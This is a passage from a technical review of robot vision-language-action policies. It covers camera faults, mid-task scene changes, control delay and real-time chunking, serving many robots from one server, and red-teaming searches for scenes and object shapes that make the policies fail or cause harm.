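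| Policy | Scene camera stale | Wrist camera stale | Scene camera missing | Wrist camera missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 37.2% | 10.9% | 43.2% | 15.3% |
| π0 | 32.9% | 21.2% | 48.8% | 7.6% |
| π0.5 | 21.4% | 19.7% | 43.3% | 2.2% |
| FastWAM | 21.7% | 12.4% | 19.7% | 0.6% |
| LingBot-VA | 55.8% | 13.3% | 40.6% | 1.4% |
| LaWAM | 10.0% | 23.3% | 0.9% | 35.0% |

Five of the six policies depend more on the wrist camera, and LaWAM depends more on the scene camera. The three VLAs did worse with stale scene-camera images than with none, so an engineer who detects that this camera is running late might do better to cut it off. Doing so would make things worse for the three world-action models, which did better with stale images than with none.

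Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, also found that losing the wrist camera can do more harm than losing both the robot's other cameras. They cut the cameras off at 30%, 45% or 60% of the time the same policy had needed to complete the same scene. A cut at a fixed control step would have come near the end of the task for a fast policy and near the beginning for a slow one.

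The effect of a fault also depends on the stage of the task. When *LIBERO-VPro* briefly blacked out the images or filled them with noise, the damage was fairly small during the grasp and larger while the arm was reaching, carrying the object or about to put it down. In the most extreme test, LingBot-VA received one real image and after that only its own predictions of the camera images. It still succeeded in 53.8% of rollouts, compared with 97.0% normally, but in only 22% on the longer tasks, where prediction errors have more time to build up.

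*LIBERO-VPro* repeated some of these tests on a real Franka arm, with 200 rollouts in all. The first task was to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, and the second was to move a box from one side to the other. The table shows successes out of ten.

| Condition | π0.5, pick and place | π0.5, move | LaWAM, pick and place | LaWAM, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Scene camera late by one replanning cycle | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
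| Scene camera black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Target hidden from the scene camera only | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another object in the target's usual place | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The late image cut π0.5's success from 100% to 20% on the pick-and-place task but left it at 100% on the box-moving task. *LIBERO-VPro* attributes this to the number of stages, since picking and placing takes several movements that each depend on the one before, while moving the box takes fewer. A delay that is harmless in one task can therefore cause failures in another, even with the same robot and policy.

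Each condition had only ten trials, so even ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of 26%, and LaWAM's drop from eight to four on the moving task could easily be chance. The larger drops are too big to be chance. They also support the simulated finding about familiar positions, since the two policies together succeeded only once in 40 trials with another object in the target's place. The simulation predicted the effect of a missing scene camera less well. π0.5 succeeded in 43% of those simulated rollouts but in only one of 20 real ones, though the real test replaced the camera's images only with black ones, while the simulated figure averages several replacements.

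Robots complete more of a task when the disruption is milder. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) disturbed a real robot's view about 30% of the way through three tasks, with 20 trials per task and condition. On a scale where 1 means a completed task, the robot averaged 0.46 with artificial blur or fog, and 0.51 with the lights off or mesh over the overhead camera. SALT, a method that adapts the policy during the rollout, raised these scores to 0.61 and 0.62.

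### The same kind of change, before and during the task

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies on eight tasks. The 20 mid-task changes lowered success by an average of 26.5 points, and the 22 static changes by about 32. The mid-task and static changes are different, but some have a counterpart in the other group.

The two tests in each pair often give different results. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of rollouts when the container or other receiving object stood in a new position from the start, but in only 29.2% when it moved after the robot had grasped the object to be placed. The order was reversed for camera changes, with 6.3% success when the change was present from the start and 60.8% when it happened mid-task. The order also depends on the policy, because π0.5 did better when the receiver moved mid-task (78%) than when it started in a new position (64%). These results show that a static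 test is a poor substitute for a mid-task one, but they can't isolate the effect of timing as *CALVIN-MAX* does, because the paired changes may differ in size and duration.

A policy can also have a high average score and still almost never recover from a particular fault. LingBot-VA had the best mid-task average, at 81.8%. But in one of the 20 tests, where the object leaves the gripper on the way and ends up within reach, LingBot-VA recovered and completed the task in about 1% of rollouts, compared with 66% for π0.5.

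One static change, labelled S20, reduced the success rates of nine policies to zero and those of another six to 5% or less. The appendix defines S20 as a fixed delay or a change in the control rate, the replanning rate or the number of movements executed from each chunk, depending on the task's configuration. The zeros therefore can't be attributed to delay alone. The tasks were still possible under S20, since X-VLA succeeded in 71.7% of rollouts and LingBot-VA in 86.7%. A temporary delay during the task did far less harm, and π0.5 still succeeded in 87.5% of those rollouts.

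### When fresh images do not help

To find out whether policies use what they see after a change, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compared live images with frozen ones. The frozen condition held the last image from before the change for an interval equal to one-eighth of the policy's usual number of computations per task. Freezing the image also does harm when nothing has changed, so the comparison subtracts that effect:

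$$G = (S_{\text{change, live}} - S_{\text{change, frozen}}) - (S_{\text{no change, live}} - S_{\text{no change, frozen}})$$

A positive $G$, the desired result, means that live images matter more after a change than they normally do. The average $G$ was negative for all five policies tested, ranging from −4.1 points for π0.5 to −19.8 points for OpenVLA-OFT.

But $G$ is hard to interpret when a policy nearly always fails. After the target moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of rollouts with live images and 0% with frozen ones, so live images could add at most 5.4 points. When nothing changed, they added 51.5 points. The resulting $G$ of −46.1 mainly reflects how poorly the policy performs after the target moves.

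The separate success rates are more informative. After the robot lost the object on the way, π0.5 succeeded in 65.3% of rollouts with live images and 19.4% with frozen ones, so it clearly used the new view to find the object again. After an obstacle appeared in the arm's path, four of the five policies did better with frozen images. Cosmos Policy, a world-action model, succeeded in 50.0% of rollouts with frozen images and 9.0% with live ones. Seeing the obstacle seems to have disrupted a motion that would often have reached the goal anyway. However, the arm may have hit the obstacle in rollouts that still counted as successes, so these results don't justify hiding obstacles from a robot.

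This may also be why replanning more often did not reliably help in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. A policy that misreads the changed scene gains little from looking at it more often. The two world-action models in that experiment, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, did better with shorter intervals between observations, while a VLA called Anchor-Align did better with longer ones. OpenVLA-OFT did badly at every interval. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they varied the interval for four policies in *LIBERO-MAX*. At all 18 settings, the success rate was 11.1 to 23.0 percentage points lower with a mid-task change than without one. X-VLA's success rate rose from 10.8% to 39.2% when it executed 16 movements between observations instead of two.

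### Faults in combination

In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, some pairs of individually mild faults caused most attempts to fail. Changing how an object fits into its container and the angle at which it has to go in left five policies with success rates between 69.6% and 87.5%. Recolouring objects left them between 86.7% and 99.2%. With both faults, success fell to between 9.2% and 12.9%. If the two faults had acted independently, π0.5 would have succeeded about 65% of the time, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. Combining the altered fit with a timing mismatch between the arm and the gripper was about as harmful, with success rates between 11.3% and 12.5%.

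These collapses should be checked before anyone relies on them. The tests use eight tasks, so a policy that always succeeded at one and failed at the other seven would score 12.5%. Very different policies all scored close to that. All three combinations that left every policy near this figure include the altered fit, so the version of it used in combinations may simply have made most of the tasks much harder.

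When something blocked the place where the object had to go, the five policies succeeded in 15% to 21% of rollouts, but when the experimenters also displaced the robot's joints, success rose to between 60% and 81%. A second fault should not make a task several times easier, so the single and combined tests probably differ in some other way. Results for each task, with every fault applied at the same settings alone and in combination, would show whether they do.

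When other changes were combined, such as recoloured objects, a new table texture and different lighting, the policies still succeeded in 75% to 87% of rollouts. The combinations most likely to cause failure are probably those that require the policy to recover. π0.5 succeeded in 65.3% of rollouts after losing the object and in 76.9% after the receiver moved, but in only 22.9% when both happened.

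### What extra training fixed

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also trained π0.5 further on 800 demonstrations with faults and 800 ordinary ones. The faults came from five families, each with a static and a mid-task version, and the test used the same families. The eight evaluation tasks appeared only in the ordinary demonstrations, which came from all 40 LIBERO tasks.

| Change | π0.5 before | π0.5 after |
|---|---|---|
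| Target in a new position | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Receiver in a new position | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8% | 96.3% |
| Moved camera | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| Robot's joints in a new position | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Average | 47.9% | 70.1% |

Obstacles account for more than two-thirds of the average gain. Without them, the gain is about 9 points. Training barely helped when the receiver was moved, and the robot still failed in nearly four out of five rollouts when the camera was moved. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 57.1% of the camera tests without any of this training, so the choice of policy mattered more there than the extra demonstrations. Every family of faults in the test was also in the training, so the test does not show how the robot would respond to an unfamiliar one.

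## Delay experiments in simulation and on real robots

When the scene changes during a task, the arm keeps following its old plan until a new image has passed through the whole control loop. Some simulators, such as RoboTwin, leave out this delay by pausing the simulated world while the policy computes, so a slow policy scores as well as a fast one. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) instead keeps the simulated world running at a fixed rate and holds back each result until its delay has passed. On real robots, testers can add delay to what the hardware already has.

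### The parts of a delay

The total delay starts with the camera, which takes time to capture an image. The network then carries the image to the computer that runs the policy, which is often not on the robot. The policy computes its movements, the commands travel back, and the motors take time to respond. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, define the inference delay as the part between receiving an observation and having the movements. If that takes a time $\delta$ and a control step lasts $\Delta t$, the delay in steps is

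$$d = \left\lfloor \frac{\delta}{\Delta t} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. In their set-up, π0.5 takes 97 ms to compute a chunk with their method, real-time chunking, and the network adds 10 to 20 ms. At 20 ms a step, 107 to 117 ms rounds down to five steps, but Black and colleagues put the delay at about six. Their more detailed measurements may explain the difference.

| Part of the delay | Fixed robots | Mobile robots |
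|---|---|---|
| Policy computation | 97.4 ms | 96.9 ms |
| Network | 6.9 ms | 21.2 ms |
| Resizing images | 1.4 ms | 11.2 ms |
| Other | 3.0 ms | 9.7 ms |
| Total | 108.8 ms (5 steps) | 139.0 ms (6 steps) |

Studies round delays to whole steps differently. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rounds up, so at 50 ms a step it counts a 73 ms delay as two steps, whereas the formula gives one. Delays are therefore easier to compare in milliseconds.

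Published delay figures can also leave out much of the total delay. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) splits a policy into a fast part that produces movements in about 4.6 ms and a slow part that interprets images and language in about 319 ms. Queueing adds around 45 ms. The 4.6 ms figure alone would be a poor measure of how quickly the robot responds to a new object.

The delay also depends on where the policy runs. In *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Agouzoul (2026) lists calculated delays for π0 that range from 3 ms on a data-centre graphics card with no network to 273 ms on a distant server reached over 4G. At 50 steps a second, these are delays of zero and 13 steps. The calculations assume efficient software. For the RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, Agouzoul gives 31 ms, whereas Wen and colleagues measured 61 ms for the similar π0.5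 with its standard software and 33 ms with an optimised version.

### What the robot does in the meantime

The simplest way to handle delay is to wait. In experiments by Black and colleagues, a robot using this method executes 25 movements in half a second, then holds still until the next chunk of movements is ready. Without added delay, each pause lasts about 0.09 seconds. With 200 ms of added delay, it lasts about 0.29 seconds, so the arm is still 37% of the time. The pauses also make the robot move differently from the demonstrations it learned from.

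Alternatively, the robot can continue with old movements while the policy computes new ones. When the new chunk arrives, the robot skips its first $d$ movements because their time has passed. This avoids the pause, but the new chunk may not fit the arm's current motion. For example, the old chunk may take the arm over an obstacle and the new one may take it underneath. Both plans are valid, but the arm is already rising when the new chunk arrives, so switching makes it jerk downwards. *DEFLECT* (2026) describes how, even without a visible jerk, the arm can drift off course as movements based on old images accumulate.

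A third option, temporal ensembling, averages the movements planned for the same moment in overlapping chunks. This smooths small differences, but the average of a path over the obstacle and a path under it leads into the obstacle.

### How real-time chunking works

Real-time chunking also keeps the arm moving, but it generates each new chunk to fit the old one. It works with policies that start from random numbers and turn them into movements over several rounds, as π0.5 does. For a chunk of 50 movements and a delay of six steps, the procedure is as follows:

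1. After the robot has executed 25 movements, the system takes the latest observation. The old chunk has 25 movements left.
2. The system predicts the next delay from the longest of the last ten, here six steps.
3. It freezes the next six movements, because the robot will execute them before the new chunk is ready.
4. It generates a new chunk of 50 movements that closely matches the six frozen ones, follows the other 19 old ones more loosely, and is free after that.
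5. When the new chunk is ready, the robot starts with its seventh movement.

A weight $W_i$ sets how closely movement $i$, counted from zero, has to match the old chunk. For a chunk of $H$ movements, of which the robot has executed $s$,

$$W_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i < d \\ c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d \le i < H-s \\ 0 & i \ge H-s \end{cases} \qquad c_i = \frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}$$

In the example, the weight is 1 for the first six movements, 0.88 for the seventh, 0.19 for the sixteenth and almost zero for the twenty-fifth. Black and colleagues found that matching only the frozen movements often failed to keep the new chunk on the same plan, especially when the delay was short.

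The policy builds the chunk in $n = 5$ rounds, as $\tau$ goes from 0 to 1. Each round changes the chunk $A^\tau$ by

$$A^{\tau+1/n} = A^\tau + \frac{1}{n}\left[v + \min\left(\beta,\ \frac{\tau^2+(1-\tau)^2}{\tau(1-\tau)}\right) g\right]$$

Here $v$ is the change the policy would make on its own, and $g$ is a correction towards the old movements, scaled by the weights. The cap $\beta = 5$ is needed because the fraction is infinite in the first round, and very strong corrections made the chunks erratic. Computing $g$ increases computation time from 76 to 97 ms.

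The method requires $d \le s \le H-d$, so with a chunk of 50 movements it can handle a delay of at most 25 steps, or half a second. The method doesn't shorten the delay, so the robot still reacts late if the soup tin slips.

### Six tasks and 480 rollouts

Black and colleagues tested the method with π0.5 on a two-armed robot. The tasks were lighting a candle with a match, plugging in an ethernet cable, folding a shirt, folding laundry from a bin, moving a blanket and pillows on a bed, and putting dishes in a sink. They compared real-time chunking with waiting and with two versions of temporal ensembling, one that executed 25 movements at a time and one that computed new chunks as often as possible.

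The researchers tested two methods, real-time chunking and waiting, at the basic delay and with 100 and 200 ms added. The two averaging methods could run only at the basic delay. For each of the eight combinations of method and delay, the researchers ran ten trials per task on six tasks. The 480 trials took 28 hours of robot time.

The researchers measured throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken. Real-time chunking had the highest average throughput at every delay, and its lead was statistically significant with 100 and 200 ms added. Its throughput did not fall as the delay grew, while the throughput of the robot that waited fell steadily. Real-time chunking also completed the tasks sooner even after the researchers subtracted the pauses, which suggests it made fewer mistakes. In the candle task, where the robot could not retry, real-time chunking reached a clearly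 higher final score.

With either 100 or 200 ms of added delay, both averaging methods shook the arms so violently that the robot's protective stop triggered. Black and colleagues did not isolate the cause. A likely explanation is that a longer delay makes successive chunks differ more, so their average matches neither plan. Each correction would also arrive after the arm has moved, causing it to overshoot and correct again.

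But averaging cannot explain every case. For the version that executes 25 movements at a time, Black and colleagues give the number of movements that can be averaged as $H - s - 2d$. This is 17 at the basic delay of about four steps, but negative with 200 ms added, so the arm must have jumped from one chunk to the next without any averaging.

### Delay matters most when objects move

None of those six tasks involved an object that moved on its own. Wen and colleagues modified four LIBERO tasks so that the target moved along a closed path, and ran 200 rollouts per condition. When the target was almost still, making the robot wait 200 ms for each chunk changed π0.5's success rate by only a few percentage points. When a plate moved at 10 cm per second, a 100 ms delay cut the success rate for placing a bowl on it from 71.5% to 40.5%. The success rate for picking a bowl off a moving cabinet fell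 less, from 86.5% to 74.0%.

Delay hurt performance in two ways. First, the robot aimed at where the target had been. The plate moves 2 cm in 200 ms, and the bowl has to land within 3 cm of its centre. Second, pausing to wait slowed the arm's approach, by 34% in a task where it dropped a package into a moving basket. At a delay of 200 ms, π0.5 succeeded in 48.5% of these rollouts when it waited and 81.5% when it kept moving. GR00T N1.7 improved only from 30.0% to 32.0%, so how much it helps to keep moving depends on the policy.

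Computing more often also helps when the delay is short. If a waiting robot executes $s$ movements per chunk, the average age of the observation behind each movement is $(s-1)/2 + d$ steps. If the policy computes continuously and the robot switches to each new chunk as soon as it is ready, the average age is $(3d-1)/2$ steps. At 50 ms a step and $s=5$, a waiting robot with no delay acts on images that are 100 ms old on average, while a robot that computes continuously with a 50 ms delay acts on images that are 50 ms old. With a plate moving at 12.5 cm per second, the success rate was 51.5% for the waiting robot and 70.0% for the continuously computing one. With a delay of 200 ms, the average ages are almost the same, at 300 ms for waiting and 275 ms for continuous computing.

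Wen and colleagues repeated the test on a small real arm, an SO-101 controlled by MolmoAct2, with delays of 267, 367 and 467 ms. With still targets, the robot succeeded in every rollout at every delay, so testing without motion would have revealed no problem. When a small bag moved at 2 cm per second, the robot picked it up and placed it in a bowl in three of five rollouts at the shortest delay and none at the longest. Five rollouts are too few to measure the size of the effect, but its direction matches the simulation results.

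### Other tests of real-time chunking

Real-time chunking has done less well in other laboratories. Agouzoul compared it with three alternatives on LIBERO, using SmolVLA, a small VLA. As the delay rose from zero to 20 steps, success fell from about 75% to 20% with real-time chunking and from 61% to about 11% with plain switching between chunks. A2C2, a small network that corrects each movement using the current observation, did best at delays of four steps or more. It still succeeded in about 58% of rollouts at 20 steps, though it needs 75% more computation per chunk than plain switching.

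With no delay, real-time chunking scored about 14 points higher than plain switching, which is too much for chance with 400 rollouts each. The two should have matched, because the robot executed all 50 movements of each chunk and so left no overlap for real-time chunking to use. Something else must have differed between the two conditions, perhaps the training of the underlying policy.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, train the policy to handle delay instead of correcting for delay during use. They leave the first part of each chunk of movements out of the training score, because the robot would still be executing old movements during a delay. The length of this part varies, so one policy learns to handle different delays. The method adds at most 1.5% to the parameter count and no computation time.

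In Kinetix, a simulator of fast two-dimensional physics tasks, the original policy's success rate fell from 82.8% to 45.1% as the delay rose from zero to four steps. With masked training, it fell only from 88.8% to 77.9%. Extra training without the masks gave no benefit.

Wang and colleagues also ran three grasping tasks on a Franka arm, with 30 trials per method and task. The total delay was 122 to 140 ms without real-time chunking, and chunking added 55 to 64 ms. The table gives the average progress, where 1 means the robot reached, lifted, carried and placed the object.

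| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Plain switching | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Temporal ensembling | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Real-time chunking | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Masked training | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

With 75 and 150 ms of added delay on the hard task, masked training stayed ahead and real-time chunking became much worse. Temporal ensembling caused no reported emergency stops, unlike in the tests by Black and colleagues. This may be because this arm ran at 15 steps a second instead of 50, so a similar delay covered far fewer steps. The tasks were also simpler, so overlapping chunks may have differed less. Averaging can therefore cause violent shaking, but it doesn't on every robot.

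### Replanning when the scene changes

Frequent replanning helps a robot respond to change, but every switch between action chunks can disturb a precise motion. *React When You Need To* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes replanning depend on the scene. Up to 15 times a second, a small network compares the current image with the image used to compute the current chunk. It estimates how far a person's movements would have departed from the chunk by now. If the estimate exceeds the 90th percentile for undisturbed demonstrations twice in a row, the policy computes a new chunk immediately. Otherwise, the robot executes as much of the old chunk as it can without pausing.

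The researchers tested this on a real Franka arm with π0.5, in 20 trials per setting. The robot carried a cube past a still obstacle, carried it past a person's hand that repeatedly moved into its path, or placed an object on a plate that a person kept moving. The robot ran at 30 control steps a second, and the fixed gap in the table is the number of steps between finishing one computation and starting the next.

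| Method | Still obstacle, full task | Moving hand, avoided | Moving hand, full task | Moving plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Real-time chunking | 0% | 95% | 15% | 40% |
| Fixed gap of 0 steps | 0% | 95% | 0% | 30% |
| Fixed gap of 45 steps | 100% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Event-triggered | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% |

The waiting robot succeeded in every trial with a still obstacle but never avoided the moving hand in 20 trials. A success rate measured in a still scene would therefore have been useless as evidence of safety around people. Robots that replanned frequently usually avoided the hand but failed to pick up the cube.

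Wu and colleagues attribute the failed grasps to frequent switching between chunks. This fits the results with fixed gaps, where success at picking up the cube in the still setting rose from 0% with no gap to 30% with a gap of five steps and 100% with 25. Frequent switching does not explain why real-time chunking, with a gap of 20 steps, never picked up the cube. The cause may be how they implemented or tuned real-time chunking, so the 0% is weak evidence against the method in general.

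The event detector also had the advantage of training on 160 demonstrations per task with changing scenes. Its perfect score with a moving hand does not show how it would respond to an unfamiliar disturbance, such as a falling box.

### Learning while the delay continues

Delay also causes a problem for robots that keep learning by trial and error. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the current state and the chosen movement determine the chances of what happens next. Suppose the gripper is 5 cm from the soup tin when the policy starts computing. In one rollout, movements chosen earlier but not yet made bring the gripper closer to the tin, and in another they move it away. The policy receives the same state both times, but the same choice leads to different results, so the algorithm cannot learn which choice is good.

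In *Learning to Act While Waiting*, Zhu, Khalil and colleagues (2026) give the learning algorithm the missing information. They leave the VLA unchanged and train a small second policy to choose the random numbers from which the VLA generates its movements. This policy receives the movements already generated for the robot to execute during the delay. It also receives a newer observation than the VLA does, because the VLA needs the random numbers only after interpreting its images.

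The real-robot tests used a pair of UR5e arms on three tasks: plugging in a power connector, putting a shoe in a narrow bag, and picking up and positioning a bag. The delay was ten steps at 60 steps a second, or 167 ms, and the second observation was three steps newer than the first. The method's success rate rose from about 40% to nearly 100% within 100 to 125 training episodes. Reinforcement learning without the extra information had difficulty reaching 80% on two of the tasks and took nearly twice as long to match the method on the shoe task.

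The newer observation made a clear difference only in the bag-positioning task; in the other two, knowing the old movements was enough. The success rates are averages over the last ten episodes, which are too few to rule out frequent failures. Zhu and colleagues varied the delay only in simulation, where their method lost less performance than ordinary reinforcement learning as the delay grew.

### Ten robots on one server

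When several robots share a server, each may have to wait for the others. A robot has to stop if it runs out of movements to execute before the next chunk arrives. Bansal, He and colleagues (2026) call this starvation in *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving*. Computing for several robots at once is more efficient but delays every answer. On their server, π0.5 takes 73 ms for one robot, 142 ms for three and 211 ms for five.

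Starvation is unavoidable when serving every robot once takes longer than a chunk lasts. If ten robots each execute at most ten movements per chunk, at 30 a second, a chunk lasts at most 333 ms. Serving the robots in groups of three takes about 47 ms per robot, or 475 ms for all ten, so each robot has no movements to execute for at least 30% of the time. Bansal and colleagues measured 36% to 44% with ten real arms in this set-up, depending on how the server chose which robots to serve.

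In the next experiment, one arm picked toy bricks off a turntable while nine sorted stationary bricks. The turntable arm used up to ten movements per chunk, and the others used up to 20. When the server always served the robots that would run out of movements soonest, the turntable arm had none left for 43% of its steps and sorted 3.7 bricks a minute. A scheduler that simulated the effect of each choice and gave the turntable arm five times the weight cut that share to 13% and raised the arm's output to 8.3 bricks a minute. The combined output of all ten arms rose from 83 to 99 bricks a minute.

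With five turntable arms, the same weighting nearly doubled their output but cut the other five's output by 31%, leaving the total almost unchanged. Scheduling can change which robots wait, but it can't make up for a server that is too slow. These figures come from only three one-minute runs per condition. In some comparisons, output rose even though starvation also rose, which Bansal and colleagues attribute partly to noise and partly to smoother switching between chunks.

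### A recipe for testing delay

Together, these studies suggest a practical test. The table shows how much of it each one carried out.

| Study | Delay log | Added fixed delay | Varying delay | Slowest cases | Moving objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | Four parts | Both | No | No | Simulation |
| Wang and colleagues | Three parts, as ranges | Both | No | No | Simulation |
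| Wen and colleagues | Computation only | Both | No | Computation only | Both |
| Wu and colleagues | Total in steps | No | No | No | Real robot |
| Zhu and colleagues | Total in steps | Simulation | No | No | Simulation |
| Bansal and colleagues | Computation and network | Simulation | Simulation | No | Real robot |

The tester should first log when the camera captures the image, when the image reaches the policy, when the movements are ready, when they reach the robot, and when the arm responds. None of the six studies reports camera or motor delay separately. An external camera that films a flashing light and the arm's response to it would measure the total delay, including the camera's and the motors'.

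The next step is to add fixed delays, from the robot's own delay up to the point where performance fails, and then delays that vary around the same median. In simulation, Bansal and colleagues drew network delays from a log-normal distribution, which produces mostly ordinary delays and a few very long ones. Increasing the variation around a median of 50 ms each way hardly changed output, but raising the median steadily reduced it. Their system kept a buffer of movements and was tested on ordinary LIBERO tasks, so the result may not hold for a robot reaching for a moving object.

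Varying delays are worth testing on real robots because some methods depend on predicting them. Real-time chunking freezes enough movements to cover the longest of the last ten delays. If the next chunk takes longer than that to arrive, the robot runs past the frozen movements, and the new chunk may no longer fit what the robot has already done. The total delay on Black and colleagues' robots had a standard deviation of only 2 to 7 ms, well under one step, so their experiment hardly tested this.

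An average doesn't show how long the longest delays are. A robot that computes three action chunks a second has one of its slowest 1% of delays about every 33 seconds. Testers should therefore report the 99th percentile and the maximum delay as well as the mean, and check whether failures follow long delays. Wen and colleagues report the 99th percentile of computation time on four graphics cards, but they held the delay constant when measuring each success rate.

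Finally, the tasks should include objects that move at several speeds, and each task should have a version with a still object for comparison. Where people may be near the robot, the test should also include an obstacle that enters the arm's path, and record every contact. Of the six studies, only the one by Wu and colleagues scored contact with an obstacle, and none measured the force of contact.

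## Deliberate searches for failures

In the tests described so far, the tester chooses the faults in advance. A search instead uses the results of earlier rollouts to choose later ones, so it moves towards conditions in which the robot does badly. Searching for situations in which a system fails or does harm is called red teaming, after the military practice of having one team play the enemy.

### Why random tests waste rollouts

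Random changes tend to produce scenes too easy or too hard to be informative. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, varied 25 settings in LIBERO-Spatial, including the positions of objects, the camera and the light. They ran each scene four times and looked for scenes with both failures and successes, because a success proves the task is still possible. Each sampling method had 3,200 rollouts, enough for 800 scenes. Sampling evenly from the full range of every setting produced an average of 179 such scenes for π0.5, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST. The policies failed consistently in most of the others. Sampling close to the default settings produced scenes in which the two stronger policies rarely failed.

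To set up a search, the tester decides what may change, how to score each rollout, and how to choose the next scene from the scores. In the soup task, the tester might let a glass stand anywhere on the table and check whether the arm knocks it over. If the arm passes to the left of the glass, the next scene has the glass further left.

The task also has to stay possible. Otherwise, a search for task failures could simply put the tin out of reach. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, simplified here, the search solves

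$$\max_{s}\ \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \ge \delta$$

where $s$ is the starting scene, $\tau$ is the rollout that follows, $C$ measures harm, $R$ measures progress on the task, and $\delta$ is the least progress that counts as success.

Simulators usually can't calculate which small change would make a scene harder for the policy. Most searches therefore try a batch of scenes, keep the hardest ones and create variations of them. Zhao and colleagues' method, Q-DEG, searches this way but adds two safeguards. If a change contradicts the instruction, for example by moving a bowl away from the plate it should be next to, a program makes the smallest correction needed for the scene to match the instruction again. A scene scores zero if the policy fails all four rollouts, which keeps the search away from impossible tasks. But this rule also discards scenes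 that a better robot could complete, and some of those may reveal the policy's worst weaknesses.

A search that only maximises the failure rate tends to find the same weakness repeatedly. Q-DEG therefore groups scenes by the policy's internal response to the first images, and gives extra credit for failures in groups where it has found few. On all three policies tested, it found a wider variety of failure scenes than a search for failures alone. On π0.5, the most robust of the three, it also found a larger number of failure scenes.

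*FATE-VLA* (2026) compared six ways of choosing 200 test scenes. Choosing scenes only for being different from earlier ones changed the share of failures by at most 1.5 percentage points compared with random choice. Searches guided by a learned model of earlier failures produced a higher share of failures than either. The exception was OpenVLA, which failed in 95.3% to 97.5% of scenes whatever the method, so a better search could find few additional failures.

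A search for failures depends on accurate scoring. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of automatic success checks, describes a check that reports success once the robot lifts a bottle by 3 cm, even if the robot never shakes the bottle as the task requires. A search using this check would miss every rollout in which the robot lifted the bottle but didn't shake it. A check that fails correct rollouts would instead draw the search towards scenes where nothing is wrong, so someone should watch recordings of the worst scenes before reporting them.

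### Small changes to an object's shape

Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, searched for object shapes that make a policy fail. The simulator represents an object's surface as a mesh of small triangles, and the search bends this mesh:

1. A person or a vision-language model chooses some points on the surface to move and others to hold still.
2. A program moves the chosen points by random amounts and bends the rest of the surface smoothly to follow them.
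3. The policy attempts the task with each new shape, from many starting positions in parallel.
4. The program copies the shapes with the lowest success rates, moves a random selection of points on each copy, and repeats the test.

The policies were single-skill specialists, not VLAs. One grasped 22 household objects, one opened a drawer, and two inserted a plug. The table shows the share of its original success rate that each policy lost on the worst shapes. The last column shows the loss when the search could move the points only a short distance on average.

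| Task | Points chosen by a model | Points chosen by a person | Small changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 76.3% | 63.4% | 58.3% |
| Opening a drawer | 61.9% | 98.9% | 44.7% |
| Inserting a plug, using exact positions | 67.4% | 74.0% | 60.9% |
| Inserting a plug, using a 3D scan | 77.7% | 71.7% | 43.4% |

The choice of points mattered most for the drawer. A tester who used the points the model chose would have reported a loss of 62% and missed shapes on which the policy failed almost every time.

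The search itself accounts for less of the damage than it appears to in the table. On the grasping task, random changes that did not build on earlier results reduced the policy's success rate by 63.3%, compared with 76.3% for the full method, so even a crude search was enough to expose the policy's fragility.

Goel and colleagues then 3D-printed some of the shapes. In 40 trials per shape, a real xArm 6 inserted the original plug 90% of the time and the two deformed plugs 22.5% and 55% of the time. In simulation, the success rates for the deformed plugs had been 25% and 45%. On a Franka arm, success fell from 80% to 30% for a deformed mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a deformed screwdriver, with 20 trials for each deformed object. These drops are too large to be chance, so the search had found weaknesses in the policies and not just errors in the simulator. But the team printed only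 four shapes, and they warn that simulated and real results may not agree so closely for other tasks and objects.

They also trained the plug policy further in simulation, separately for each deformed plug. Success on the real arm rose to 90% for one and 82.5% for the other, and changed little on the original plug. They don't report how a policy trained on one deformed plug handled the other, so the training may have fixed only the failure that the search found.

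### One hazard in the arm's path

RedVLA searches for harm instead of task failure. Zhang and colleagues added one hazard to ordinary LIBERO scenes and left the instruction unchanged. The robot often doesn't touch an object placed at random on the table, so they first recorded normal rollouts and marked where the hand travels, grasps, and moves back and forth. They then placed the hazard in one of these regions and used a stand-in VLA to check that it could cause the intended harm.

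The next stage adapts the scene to the policy under test. If a rollout causes no harm, the program finds $x^*$, the point where the hand came closest to the hazard. For unwanted grasps, it uses the nearest point where the gripper closed. It then moves the hazard from its position $p_k$ towards that point:

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \alpha\,\frac{x^* - p_k}{\lVert x^* - p_k \rVert}$$

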